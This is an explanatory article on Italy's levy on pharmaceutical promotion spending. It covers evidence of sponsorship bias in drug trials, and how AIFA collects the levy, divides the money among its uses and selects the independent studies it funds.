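# Levies on pharmaceutical firms to fund independent clinical research

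## What does a company control when it pays for a drug trial, and does that change the results?

A levy on pharmaceutical firms to fund independent clinical research is a legally required payment, charged only to that industry, for drug studies that no company controls. Italy has collected one since 2004, as a percentage of what drug companies spend on promotion. The arrangement is unusual, since the company that hopes to sell a drug usually pays for the research on it. The case for a levy depends on how such company funding affects medical evidence. It may distort trial results, and it may also leave useful questions untested.

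### How a drug is tested, and who pays

A new drug is tested in the laboratory and on animals before it is tested on people. Phase I trials give it to a small number of people, Phase II trials to more, and Phase III trials, the last step before a company asks for approval, to large numbers. The most important evidence comes from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the treatment. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving which treatment. Every randomised trial compares the drug with a comparator, which can be a placebo, no treatment or another active drug. The company sends its results to a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug may go on sale.

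Testing continues after approval, in what researchers call Phase IV, but for more mixed purposes. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) lists checking safety and efficacy, but also setting a drug apart from its competitors and giving sales representatives something to cite. One of her examples is a trial that Merck ran on its painkiller Vioxx after the drug was on the market. Merck's chief scientist grouped it with "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

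Late-stage trials cost $35 million on average, according to estimates collected by Oostrom, and industry funds about 70% of all trials. In 2000, drug companies were already spending about $3.77 billion on grants for clinical trials, compared with $750 million from the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to *Patents, profits & American medicine* (Angell and Relman, 2002). Among 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68% had industry funding and industry employees helped analyse the data in 47%, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*.

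### What the sponsor decides

The sponsor of a trial is the company or institution legally responsible for it, and usually the one that designs it and holds the data. A university can sponsor a trial that a charity pays for, but when industry initiates a trial, the company is generally both sponsor and funder, and its contracts with the investigators often secure its control, according to *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the current guidance on writing trial protocols. Companies give much of the work to university researchers or to contract research organisations, which are firms that run trials for a fee, but still have influence over them. As Rodwin points out in *Independent Clinical Trials to Test Drugs* (2012), the sponsor picks these researchers, they depend on it for income, and they report to it rather than to the regulator.

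Angell and Relman, both former editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, described contracts that let a company design the trial, keep and analyse the data, write the paper or review it first, and decide whether it could be published. Journals have since pressed more for disclosure of the funder's role than for separation of the funder from the research. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion guidance on reporting finished trials, gives as an example of good reporting a paper declaring that its funder, Merck, had a role in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing.

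All of this is legal, and it lets a company tilt a trial without falsifying anything. Trials of antipsychotics, which doctors prescribe for schizophrenia, are a good example. For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) collected 42 reports of trials comparing newer antipsychotics, 33 of them company-funded. They masked the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 sponsored trials, then asked two physicians who did not know the funders which drug had come out ahead. The sponsor's drug did so in 27 of the 30. Rival companies had produced contradictory evidence about the same pair of drugs. According to California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company's Treatments*, Eli Lilly's olanzapine beat Janssen's risperidone in all five comparisons that Eli Lilly funded, but risperidone won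 three of the four that Janssen funded.

How could honest trials do that? Take the choices in roughly the order in which a sponsor makes them.

A company that pays for a trial can choose the question, the comparator and the outcome to measure together. If its drug causes little weight gain, the company can measure weight gain and compare the drug with one well known for causing it. The trial will be sound, but its result will be predictable.

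The choice of doses can favour the sponsor's drug. Studies in the mid-1990s found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day. Above that, patients had more extrapyramidal effects (movement problems such as stiffness and tremor) and no extra benefit. Janssen, which makes risperidone, used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials, while its competitors consistently used higher doses, up to 12 mg in several trials. *Discontinuation of treatment of schizophrenic patients is driven by poor symptom response* describes a 28-week trial that compared olanzapine at 10 to 20 mg with risperidone at 4 to 12 mg, so a patient who had side effects on 4 mg of risperidone could not move to a lower dose. Heres and colleagues acknowledge that the planners of the earliest trials probably did not yet have the evidence on dose. Olanzapine's competitors also capped it at 15 mg in several trials, which excluded its most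 effective dose, 20 mg.

The choice of patients can also affect the results. Risperidone had been on sale for more than five years when trials compared several newer drugs with it. Some participants may already have taken it without improving, which would put it at a disadvantage, and the published reports seldom stated whether the investigators had excluded them. A short trial can disadvantage risperidone too, because doctors must raise its dose gradually, which olanzapine does not require, and the trial may end before risperidone has had its full effect. Companies have their own reason to prefer short trials, since every month of testing uses up a month of patent life.

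The choice of analysis can also influence the results. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a drug is worse than its comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. Heres and colleagues found two trials of ziprasidone, a Pfizer drug, in which the margin would have let it pass with little more than 60% of the comparator's effect. When patients drop out, the analyst can carry their last measurement forward or count only those who stayed. In one report, the first method showed no significant difference, and the authors presented the results of the second in detail.

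Publication is the last stage a company can control. Unfavourable results sometimes appeared in a single sentence at the end of the results section, or not at all. Some trials were presented at several conferences under different first authors, which made each look like several trials. *Maintenance of response with atypical antipsychotics in the treatment of schizophrenia*, which pools five Lilly trials, shows how completely a company can control a paper. It discloses that four Lilly employees conceived the study, one of them analysed the data, and a writer whose firm Lilly had hired drafted the text. It concludes that olanzapine is superior to three of its four rivals.

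Most of the biases that Heres and colleagues identified were subtle, and they saw no intent to mislead. They called their account of the causes speculative because only repeating a trial without the suspect choice could prove that the choice had mattered.

### How big is the difference?

Antipsychotics might be a bad test case, since improvement in schizophrenia is measured with rating scales, which leave room for interpretation. The broadest evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews in medicine. Cochrane had not replaced this edition by August 2026. Lundh and colleagues gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other backing. Together, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption,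 the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

The main results are risk ratios, which here means the share of industry studies with a favourable outcome divided by the same share of non-industry studies. The ratio for favourable efficacy results was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in 100 non-industry studies of a treatment had favourable results, that ratio would imply about 64 in 100 industry studies. The ratio for favourable conclusions, meaning the authors' interpretation of their results, was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Conclusions also matched results less often in industry studies (0.83, 0.70 to 0.98), which suggests that some described their results too favourably. The data on harms were too limited to support a conclusion.

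Surprisingly, the reviewers found no difference between industry-funded trials and others on the standard measures of quality (how investigators generated the random sequence, whether they concealed it, how many patients they lost, and whether they reported outcomes selectively). Industry-funded trials did better on blinding. The reviewers concluded that the standard tools for assessing bias miss whatever is producing the gap in results. This fits the antipsychotic trials, where checking that patients were assigned at random would not reveal that half of them got too much risperidone.

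*Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) quotes Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, calling this "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's own grading, which rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Counting favourable outcomes also has a weakness, because it combines trials designed to answer different questions. A company that tests better drugs or picks comparators that are easier to beat will get more favourable results, even if it reports every trial accurately.

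*Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) examined whether commercial funding was linked to the size of the treatment effect. It combined eight earlier studies covering 2,725 trials in 264 meta-analyses. Each meta-analysis groups trials of much the same question, which brings the comparison closer to like with like. The results are ratios of odds ratios, where a figure below 1 means that commercially funded trials exaggerated the benefit. The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), which is no statistically significant difference. Studies that recorded only who paid gave 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), but those that assessed whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), an exaggeration of about 12%. The team had planned this split in advance but still wants the finding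 confirmed. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* already relies on the 12% figure in its guidance that researchers should spell out the funder's role.

If that holds up, company funding alone does little to change the size of the reported effect, and company control does more. This is useful to anyone designing a levy, because a law can keep the industry paying for trials while removing its control over them.

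Other counter-evidence is weaker than it looks. In heart and metabolic medicine, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* puts the ratio at 1.01, which indicates no association. But industry had funded 88% of the trials, and the authors warn that the remaining 12% were too few for a fair comparison. The evidence from non-inferiority trials is mixed. Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues (2015), in *Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, found that 55 of 57 industry-funded trials with non-inferiority or equivalence designs reached the result the sponsor wanted. Gyawali, Tessema and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Justification, Funding, Success, and Survival Outcomes of Randomized Noninferiority Trials*, found no link between industry funding and success in 23 non-inferiority trials of cancer drugs, but they did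 find that industry-funded trials more often gave no good reason for using the design.

### The defence of company trials

Companies and their defenders rightly point out that industry trials are often better run. Even Heres and colleagues credit them with central randomisation, regular audits, careful data management and staff who know the drug in detail. The nine trials in their sample without commercial funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, often too few to detect a real difference. The FDA also sets standards for methods and record-keeping and inspects trial sites. These strengths explain why industry trials do well on the standard quality measures, but not why their results favour the sponsor. Better conduct should make results more accurate, which would not explain why olanzapine did better than risperidone in Lilly's trials and worse in Janssen's.

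A more serious reply is that companies are unlikely to spend $35 million testing a drug they expect to fail, so their trials should produce favourable results even without bias. Oostrom agrees that companies test more effective drugs, and adds that they choose weaker comparators. Both habits widen the gap in simple comparisons between industry trials and others. To avoid this problem, she collected double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and compared results for the same drug, tested against the same combination of other drugs, with and without its maker's involvement. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor, for instance, did better than Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone had funded, and in one of the three with other funding.

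Across her whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker was involved, and was 73% more likely to be the best drug in its trial. The 49% figure reflects a difference of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35, so it is large partly because the base is small. Companies' choosing to fund better drugs cannot explain these results, because she compared the same drug with and without its maker's involvement. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* reports a similar pattern for statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs, and identifies sponsorship as the main factor associated with the results of industry's head-to-head trials.

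Oostrom tested whether slanted design, the explanation Heres and colleagues favoured, accounts for the gap, and found little support for it. Trials of the same drugs under different funders were similar in dose, length, size and type of patient, and adjusting for these features hardly changed the result. Most of the effect came from selective publication. Trials in which the maker's drug did well were more likely to be published, and the gap shrank when she added the unpublished ones. It was also significantly smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to refuse trials that had not been registered in advance. Some influence may still lie in design choices that her data do not capture, and a slanted dose may have mattered a great deal in particular trials even if it did not matter on average. Her study covers only psychiatry, but it is the best attempt so far to separate the causes,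 and it casts more suspicion on which trials companies make public than on how they run them.

Sara Corya of Eli Lilly told reporters that conflicting results do not cancel each other out and can help doctors understand what each drug is good at. That would be fair if doctors saw all the results and knew how to adjust for sponsorship. Oostrom calculates that a proper adjustment would correspond to 10% fewer approvals of psychiatric drugs and 8 to 18% fewer prescriptions, but these figures are rough and assume that regulators and doctors are not already adjusting for sponsorship.

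### The questions nobody pays to ask

A second problem would remain even if companies registered every trial and reported the results in full, because a registry can only list trials that somebody has decided to run.

Companies run trials that might earn them money. Angell and Relman write that without a patent, a company has no incentive to bring a drug to market. No single firm has reason to pay for more research on a drug whose patent has expired either, because any generic manufacturer could use the result to sell its own version. Companies have even less reason to test shorter treatment, since a trial showing that six months of a drug works as well as twelve would halve its sales. Drugs for rare diseases have few customers. Governments have tried to correct for that with legal incentives for these "orphan drugs", but the incentives do more for a new product than for a cheap old medicine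 that might also work.

Comparisons between competitors' drugs are a partial exception. Quigley, in *Remove the For-Profit Variable from Clinical Drug Trials*, complains that industry typically tests new drugs against placebo, so doctors don't learn whether they improve on older ones. Companies do run head-to-head trials, and the industry-funded ones enrolled 82% of the patients in the sample that Flacco and colleagues studied. But companies tend to compare only their own products. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* covers 577 trials involving the 15 companies with the most registered trials, and in 67% of them every product tested belonged to a single company.

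The NIH funded a trial of antipsychotics, known as CATIE, that included perphenazine, an older and cheaper drug that no company was promoting. Lieberman, Stroup and McEvoy reported in 2005 that perphenazine seemed about as effective as risperidone, quetiapine and ziprasidone. Patients stayed on olanzapine longest, but it caused more weight gain and worse changes in blood sugar and fats. Lilly's trials had left out the comparison with perphenazine, which mattered most to whoever was paying for the prescriptions, but they had not been simply wrong about olanzapine and risperidone.

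A levy could be spent on either problem, by repeating company trials under independent control or by running trials that no company would start. The evidence favours the second use. Registration and disclosure cost little and seem to reduce the bias in published results, although Rodwin noted in 2012 that compliance with the American registration law fell well short. Trials that no company would start, such as one of perphenazine, can't happen without other funding. That funding has to pay for enough patients, because an independent study with nine in a group is not much use.

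### Four ways to pay

Whoever pays for a drug trial usually controls it too, but the two can be separated. Rodwin reviews proposals to end companies' control of trials, and in most of them the company would still pay for the test of its own drug but have no say in how the test is done.

The drug company usually pays for the trial as its *sponsor*. It provides large sums quickly, but it has the most to gain and funds only research questions whose answers might help it sell a product.

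A *user fee* is a charge that a firm pays a regulator for a service. Since 1992 American law has required drug companies to pay the FDA for each drug it reviews. By 2002, according to Angell and Relman, the fee was more than $300,000 and such fees supplied about half the budget of the FDA's drug review centre. In return the agency doubled the number of drugs it reviewed each year and halved the time per review. Angell and Relman thought it had also begun to treat the companies as its clients. These fees pay for faster review of the sponsors' trials and do not fund new trials.

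An *earmarked levy* takes money from every firm in the industry and reserves it by law for a stated purpose. If the money goes into a pooled fund, no firm pays for the study of its own product, and a public body can choose research questions without considering who would profit. Firms get nothing in particular in return, so they have little reason to defend the scheme, and the fund depends on the government to collect the levy and spend it on research.

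*General taxation* paid for CATIE, and Quigley wants it to pay for all clinical trials, with the cost recovered through lower drug prices. Tax funding cuts the tie to industry altogether, but trials then compete with other government spending. Heres and colleagues found that sponsors' drugs won nine times out of ten, yet still thought it unlikely that public money would ever cover all the studies needed on schizophrenia.

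## How does Italy's levy on drug promotion work, and how much does it raise?

Italy's parliament adopted an earmarked levy as part of a measure to contain public spending on drugs. The government issued decree-law 269 on 30 September 2003. An Italian decree-law takes effect at once but lapses unless parliament converts it into ordinary law within 60 days. The lower house had the text before it on 19 November, according to the Camera dei Deputati's *Allegato A ai Resoconti* (2003), and parliament converted it into Law 326 five days later. The full text is in the Ministero della Salute's *Legge 326 del 2003* (2003). Much of Article 48, titled "ceiling on spending for pharmaceutical care", concerns what the national health service pays for medicines. The article also created the Italian Medicines Agency (AIFA) from 1 January 2004 and, in three short paragraphs, the levy.

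AIFA took over the work of the health ministry's medicines directorate. It draws up the list of drugs that the health service pays for and negotiates their prices with manufacturers. Article 48 also gave it the task of promoting public research on medicines. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* describes the agency as the first in Europe to have this aim. AIFA collects the levy, spends it and negotiates prices with the companies that pay it.

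### Why promotion?

Three months before the decree, the deputies Labate, Battaglia and colleagues (2003) had already proposed a national drug agency, along with measures on drug research and drug information, in *Disposizioni per la promozione della ricerca e dello sviluppo in campo farmacologico*.

Article 48 does not explain why companies should pay according to their promotional spending, but its other provisions suggest possible reasons. One stated aim was to attract pharmaceutical research and development to Italy, and a charge on research spending would have worked against that. The article also required the regions to regulate advertising to doctors, free samples and small gifts. The government seems to have wanted less promotion, or at least closer oversight of it, which made promotion a natural thing to charge.

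An article republished by Fedaiisf, a federation of Italian drug representatives, called Italy's levy "a sort of virtuous mechanism" because it diverts part of the money spent on promoting drugs into independent research on them. *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion*, a study of complaints about drug advertising in Britain and Sweden, recommended better policing of advertisements but considered this insufficient, because it cannot correct bias in how companies select, design and publish studies. The paper described the Italian levy as an attractive way to counterbalance companies' influence on research.

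Traversa (2009) makes the fullest argument for spending the money on research, in *Gli ostacoli da superare nella ricerca clinica sui farmaci*. He accepted that public incentives can bring companies into neglected fields. After the United States introduced incentives for orphan drugs in 1983, companies brought 322 of them to market by 2007. But incentives leave some questions unanswered, especially when the best treatment might not be a drug. In Traversa's example, osteoarthritis of the knee, only 9% of patients wanted more research on drugs, yet more than 80% of trials tested them. Patients and doctors were more interested in physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the disease. He saw no need for hostility between independent and commercial research, and expected companies to benefit from the skills and hospital networks that independent studies would build.

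These are good arguments for independent research, but they do not show that promotion is the best basis for a levy. The counterbalance argument comes closest, because under such a levy companies that try harder to influence prescribing pay more. How well this works depends on which promotional spending the levy covers.

### From declaration to payment

The procedure is simple and has changed little. AIFA's *Autocertificazione e relativo contributo ex art. 48, commi 17 e 18*, a notice sent to companies in March 2026, describes almost the same steps as AIFA's notice of the same title for the payment due in April 2011.

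By 30 April each year, every pharmaceutical company must declare to AIFA what it spent on promotion in the previous calendar year, using a form the health ministry approved in 2004. Companies that spent nothing must still file the form. The others subtract the cost of the staff who did the promoting and pay a percentage of the remainder by bank transfer, also by 30 April.

The law firm DLA Piper's *Medicine promotion in Italy* describes the charge as falling on promotion aimed at doctors, pharmacists and other health professionals. The rate was 5% until Law 175 of 2021, on rare diseases, added 2% from 2022. AIFA applies the combined 7% to spending after the deduction for staff. The 2021 law doesn't repeat that deduction and mentions only "self-certified" spending, so a strict reading could apply the extra 2% to the larger, gross figure.

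To claim the deduction, a company attaches a breakdown of its promotional staff, showing their number, contract types, gross annual pay and the share of their time spent on promotion. In the example on AIFA's form, one employee spends 30% of their time on promotion, two spend 50% and three spend 100%. The average is 71.67%, so the company may deduct that share of the six employees' pay. AIFA also warns that the result can never be below zero, because the deduction is taken from a total that already includes staff costs. Some companies may have left wages out of the total and then subtracted them anyway.

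AIFA mostly relies on companies to declare truthfully, and it enters whatever amount each one declares in its accounts. In the 2026 notice, it reminds them that a false declaration is a criminal matter under Italy's general rules on self-certification. It reserves the right to ask other public institutions for help in checking the figures and in dealing with companies that fail to declare or pay. Neither the notice nor the paragraphs of article 48 that set up the levy mention a fixed fine for either failure.

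AIFA's *Bilancio d'esercizio e Nota Integrativa 2025*, its annual accounts, records 91 administrative penalties imposed by the agency in 2025, all for breaches of the 2006 code on medicines rather than the levy law. The auditors' report published by AIFA (2026) mentions reminders about overdue debts and formal notices to defaulting companies, but it covers all the charges that companies owe the agency, not just the levy.

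Companies seem to pay the full levy on the promotional spending they declare. AIFA's *Revisione del Budget 2025* shows that the agency had received €47,475,922 by July 2025, exactly the amount the accounts record as due for the year. Companies also have good reason to stay on good terms with AIFA, which negotiates their prices. It is much harder to know whether they declare all their spending. A company that understates it by €1 million saves €70,000, and AIFA would have to inspect the company's books to find out.

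### What the staff deduction removes

For example, a company that spent €20 million on promotion last year, including €12 million on staff, would declare the full amount, deduct the staff costs and owe the levy on the remaining €8 million. The 5% comes to €400,000 and the 2% to €160,000, so the company pays €560,000, or 2.8% of its total promotional spending.

A competitor that also spent €20 million, but on outside advertising and printed material with no promotional staff, would pay the full 7%, or €1.4 million. That is two and a half times as much as the first company pays, though both may have had the same influence on doctors.

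This is a serious weakness in a levy meant to counterbalance promotion. When a sales representative visits a doctor, most of the company's cost is the representative's time, which the deduction removes. Companies enter gross pay on the form, so the representative's travel and brochures appear to remain in the taxed amount, but they are the smaller part of the cost. The levy therefore falls more lightly on sales visits than on advertisements and events. Article 48 contains no reason for the deduction either. The obvious guess is that it was meant to protect jobs, and staff costs may also be awkward to tax when the same employee does promotional and other work.

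The deduction also means that AIFA's revenue can be used to estimate only the industry's non-staff spending on promotion. If staff made up 60% of promotional spending across the industry, as in the example, the total would be two and a half times the taxed amount.

### Where the money goes

The levy goes into a national fund, and AIFA says that "a share of the fund" pays for research. Some descriptions give the impression that all of it does. *Italian program for independent research on drugs*, for instance, introduces the research programme by explaining that companies must pay 5% of their promotional spending into the fund.

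Article 48 reserves half of the 5% for a fund that pays for patients' medicines. The other half has four permitted uses:

- a centre for independent information about drugs;
- a programme to monitor drug safety, run with the regions;
- research on the use of drugs, especially trials that compare one drug with another, and on orphan and life-saving drugs;
- other work on information, safety and research, and the training of staff.

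The current text of the research clause also covers trials of approved drugs for unapproved uses. The law does not fix the shares within this second half, so AIFA's board decides them. The extra 2% has its own list of uses, all connected with rare diseases or innovative treatments. They include laboratory and clinical studies, patient registries, safety surveillance, the development of orphan drugs made from blood plasma, and newborn screening tests.

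The budget document shows how AIFA divided the money in 2025.

| Use | € million | Share of the whole levy |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines for patients (orphan drug fund) | 16.96 | 35.7% |
| Rare disease studies and related work (the extra 2%) | 13.56 | 28.6% |
| Other activities, including AIFA staff | 8.96 | 18.9% |
| Independent research | 5.00 | 10.5% |
| Drug safety monitoring | 2.00 | 4.2% |
| Independent information | 1.00 | 2.1% |
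| Total | 47.48 | 100% |

General independent research received about a tenth of the levy. Even if all of the extra 2% went to studies, which the law does not require, research would receive 39% of the levy. Of the €560,000 the example company paid, about €59,000 would go to independent research and €160,000 to rare diseases.

The largest item, the orphan drug fund, pays for drugs rather than research. It covers orphan drugs on the health service's behalf, and drugs not yet on the market that offer hope to patients with serious diseases. It began 2025 with about €99 million, received €17 million from the levy and paid out €21 million. At the end of the year it held €95 million, of which AIFA had committed €30 million. The spending may be worthwhile, since these patients often have no other treatment. But much of the money presumably goes back to drug companies, so it does little to counter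 the industry's control over evidence.

AIFA's accounts itemise €7.6 million of spending under "other activities" in 2025, of which roughly €6.6 million went on pay, social contributions and other payroll costs. Under this heading alone, AIFA spent more of the levy on its own staff than it set aside for independent research. The law permits this because a later provision added 60 posts that the levy helps to pay for. Article 48 also called for an information centre, but AIFA notes that no such centre currently operates and that several of its offices share the work.

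Research used to receive more. AIFA awarded about €78 million in its first three competitive calls for research proposals, or about €26 million a year from 2005 to 2007. In 2025 it set aside €5 million, partly because more than €43 million from earlier years was still unused. But the law guarantees research no minimum, because it reserves half the money for medicines and lets the agency decide how to use the rest.

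### How much the levy raises

AIFA's accounts show revenue under article 48, paragraph 18 of €32.7 million for 2024 and €31.6 million for 2025. Both figures are correct, but they differ from the amounts companies paid.

The difference comes from the way AIFA keeps its books. When it receives money for a purpose that it will pay for in a later year, it holds that money back from revenue until it has the matching expense. The notes to the accounts set out the calculation for 2025:

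| Step | € million |
|---|---|
| Levy due from companies in 2025 | 47.48 |
| Plus money from earlier years, now used | 4.90 |
| Minus money held back for running costs and projects | 2.21 |
| Minus money held back for independent research | 5.00 |
| Minus money held back for rare diseases (the extra 2%) | 13.56 |
| Revenue shown in the accounts | 31.60 |

The amount due under the levy rose by 4% in 2025, from €45.5 million to €47.5 million. The published revenue figure fell by 3% and understates the levy by a third, because it leaves out the money that AIFA has set aside for research.

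Dividing the amounts due by the levy rates gives the spending that companies declared. In 2025, the 5% charge produced €33,911,373 and the 2% charge produced €13,564,549. Both amounts imply spending of €678 million, which confirms that AIFA charges both rates on spending net of staff costs. Companies pay on the previous year's spending, so the €678 million was spent in 2024. The same calculation at the combined rate of 7% gives about €651 million for 2023.

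The early calls give a rough idea of the levy's size in its first years. Companies had made four annual payments by 2007, and research could receive at most half of each. If the €78 million came out of those four payments, they averaged at least €39 million, which implies taxed spending of at least €780 million a year. That would be more than in 2024, even before adjusting for inflation. The estimate would be too high if AIFA promised researchers money it had not yet collected, but it suggests that the taxed part of promotion has shrunk, while the extra 2% has kept the levy's income up.

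A late-stage company trial often costs tens of millions of dollars, so even the whole levy would pay for only a few a year, and the €5 million set aside for independent research would rarely pay for one. The fund therefore has to support cheaper studies, and the 151 projects in its first three calls received an average of just over €500,000 each.

### Does it discourage promotion?

The levy probably doesn't reduce advertising much, because it can only deter spending that was barely worthwhile to begin with. A company considering another €100,000 of advertising would pay €107,000 including the levy. If it expects the advertising to bring in €150,000 of extra profit before that cost, it will still go ahead.

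The levy may have prevented about €48 million of taxed promotion in 2024, roughly as much as it raised. This rough estimate assumes that companies cut taxed promotion by 1% whenever its price rises by 1%, in which case they would have spent about €726 million without the levy instead of €678 million. Total promotion would have fallen by less if companies moved some of that money to sales representatives, whose pay is exempt.

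The first year of the increase from 5% to 7% is a poor test of whether the levy discourages promotion, because companies had already done nearly all of the taxed spending when Parliament passed the law in November 2021. AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution (Notice to pharmaceutical companies)* asked for the higher rate in April 2022 on spending from 2021. Taxed spending grew by 4% between 2023 and 2024 with the 7% rate in place, so promotion did not collapse, but this doesn't show what companies would have spent without the levy. The apparent fall since the early years is also weak evidence of the levy's effect, because companies may have changed how they promote drugs for many other reasons.

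The levy is a weak deterrent, which helps keep its income steady. If it did drive promotion down, it would also raise less money for research. Lexchin (2012), in *Models for financing the regulation of pharmaceutical promotion*, proposed that any source of money for policing drug promotion should be stable, predictable, and free of perverse ties between funding and performance. The Italian levy was designed for other purposes, but these requirements are still a useful test of it. Its income is fairly stable, and AIFA can predict it reasonably well. In its original budget for 2025, AIFA forecast €44.8 million, about 6% less than companies paid.

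One weakness of the levy is that AIFA would lose income if companies promoted their drugs less. AIFA pays some of its staff from a charge on promotion, and in 2025 it earned about another €24 million by charging companies for permission to hold conferences and congresses. The accounts show no sign that this has influenced its decisions, but a country copying the levy could easily avoid the problem by paying the regulator's staff from another source.

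## Who decides which studies the Italian fund pays for?

AIFA chooses the research topics, appoints the panel that scores the proposals, and approves the final ranking. Companies have no formal part in the selection. Researchers at public and non-profit institutions propose the studies and run the ones that win funding.

Suppose a hospital doctor wants to test whether seven days of an antibiotic cure an infection as well as fourteen. No manufacturer has reason to pay for that trial, but she could apply under a call such as the one AIFA (2025) opened on antimicrobial resistance and precision medicine.

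### From proposal to ranking

Once AIFA's board has set the research budget, the call sets the subjects for research. The 2025 call lists seven kinds of study on antimicrobial resistance, and the doctor's trial would fit under strategies for appropriate use. The trial must be a Phase II, III or IV drug trial, last no more than 36 months and cost AIFA no more than €1 million. Because she hopes to show that the two courses are equivalent, she must state the largest difference she wants to rule out and how many patients she needs to do so.

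Her hospital must be a public or non-profit body. Neither the hospital nor any other centre in the trial may hold the marketing authorisation for the drug or share economic interests with the company that does. The doctor may not own the patent or share economic interests with the manufacturer. She must file a public declaration of interests and have no conflict of interest with AIFA. The call also excludes researchers who are close to retirement or already running a study that AIFA funds.

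AIFA's Independent Research Office checks these conditions and rejects proposals that duplicate studies from recent calls. The rest go to a commission that AIFA appoints for the purpose. It scores each proposal from 1 to 9 on five criteria: originality, scientific quality, feasibility, value to the health service, and the merits of the research team. A proposal needs 25 out of 45 to qualify. The commission also judges whether the budget is reasonable, and the office can then ask for a cut.

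The commission sends its ranking to AIFA's board for final approval, and AIFA publishes it. A doctor who wins funding signs a contract with AIFA and then applies to AIFA again, because it is also the regulator that authorises clinical trials.

AIFA's *Commissione di valutazione* (2025) names the 19 members of the commission that decides which studies AIFA funds under a separate call on rare diseases. A majority of them, twelve, work for AIFA itself. Five work for Italy's national public health institute, one for the University of Bologna and one for the European Medicines Agency. AIFA selected the members after reviewing their CVs and declarations of interest. Two members score each proposal blind, and the whole commission then meets to agree on the ranking.

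### How the procedure has changed

Outsiders had a larger role in the first calls. Under the procedure in AIFA's *La ricerca indipendente sui farmaci finanziata dall'Agenzia Italiana del Farmaco* (2005), the board set the general direction and an advisory research commission chose the subjects. Researchers first sent a short letter of intent, in which they had to explain why they could not get the money elsewhere. The commission picked the best letters and invited full proposals. Up to five outside experts in each area then judged the proposals. AIFA's director general appointed these experts from the commission's shortlist, and the board gave final approval.

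The commission had a great deal of power, since it chose the subjects, eliminated most applications and suggested the judges. AIFA's *La ricerca indipendente sui farmaci finanziata dall'Agenzia Italiana del Farmaco* (2006) added some checks. AIFA consulted research institutions about the subjects, and at least three commission members had to assess each letter. Scientific quality and relevance to the health service were each worth up to 35 of the 100 points, and a letter needed 70 to go forward. The call by AIFA (2007) kept the same two stages and points.

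By 2017 AIFA had dropped the letters of intent. Under AIFA's *Call 2017 for Independent Research into Medicinal Products* (2017), the health ministry's software matched each proposal with two international reviewers by expertise. Reviewers had to declare any conflict of interest before reading a proposal. A panel of independent Italian and foreign experts then settled disagreements and ranked the proposals. The call by AIFA (2018) also used two international reviewers, followed by a panel that AIFA appointed.

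| Call | Who scored the proposals | What companies could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Research commission, then outside experts | Money for studies of orphan and neglected drugs |
| 2006 | Research commission, then Italian and foreign experts | Drugs; money for orphan drug studies; up to €500,000 each for other subjects |
| 2017 | Two international reviewers, then an independent panel | Drugs; money for a whole subject area |
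| 2018 | Two international reviewers, then a panel appointed by AIFA | Drugs |
| 2025 | A panel appointed by AIFA | Money to buy the trial drugs |

The pass mark has also become easier to reach. In 2017 reviewers gave five scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), and AIFA reserved the money for projects it rated excellent, with a total of 10 or less. In 2018 it accepted totals of up to 21, presumably on the same five scores. The 2025 scale is reversed, so 9 is the best score, and the pass mark is 25, which is equivalent to 25 on the old scale. A proposal that scores 5, the midpoint, on every criterion now qualifies. This matters little when money is short, because the best proposals use it up, but weaker ones could get funded when AIFA has plenty to spend.

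### What the contract requires

The model contract for the 2018 call, AIFA's *Finanziamento dei progetti di ricerca indipendente sui farmaci* (2018), divides the grant into five payments.

| Milestone | Share | On a €1 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have signed the contract | 10% | €100,000 |
| The trial has its approvals | 30% | €300,000 |
| Half the patients have enrolled | 25% | €250,000 |
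| All the patients have enrolled | 25% | €250,000 |
| AIFA has approved the final report | 10% | €100,000 |

A research team can thus receive 40% of its grant before it enrols a patient. After the first payment, AIFA pays only against invoices or documented commitments. It can recover any money the team did not use for the study, whether the trial finished or stopped early. It can also cancel the grant if the team applies late for authorisation, fails to send its reports or overruns. The team may ask for up to 12 more months, but not more money. These terms protect public funds well, but they are hard on a trial that recruits slowly, because a team that has enrolled 45% of its patients must keep treating and following them without the third payment.

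The contract also requires the lead researcher to keep the study completely independent of commercial interests, and outside firms may help only if that independence is maintained. The applicant's institution may use the data only for non-profit purposes, while AIFA may use them for scientific, regulatory and public information purposes.

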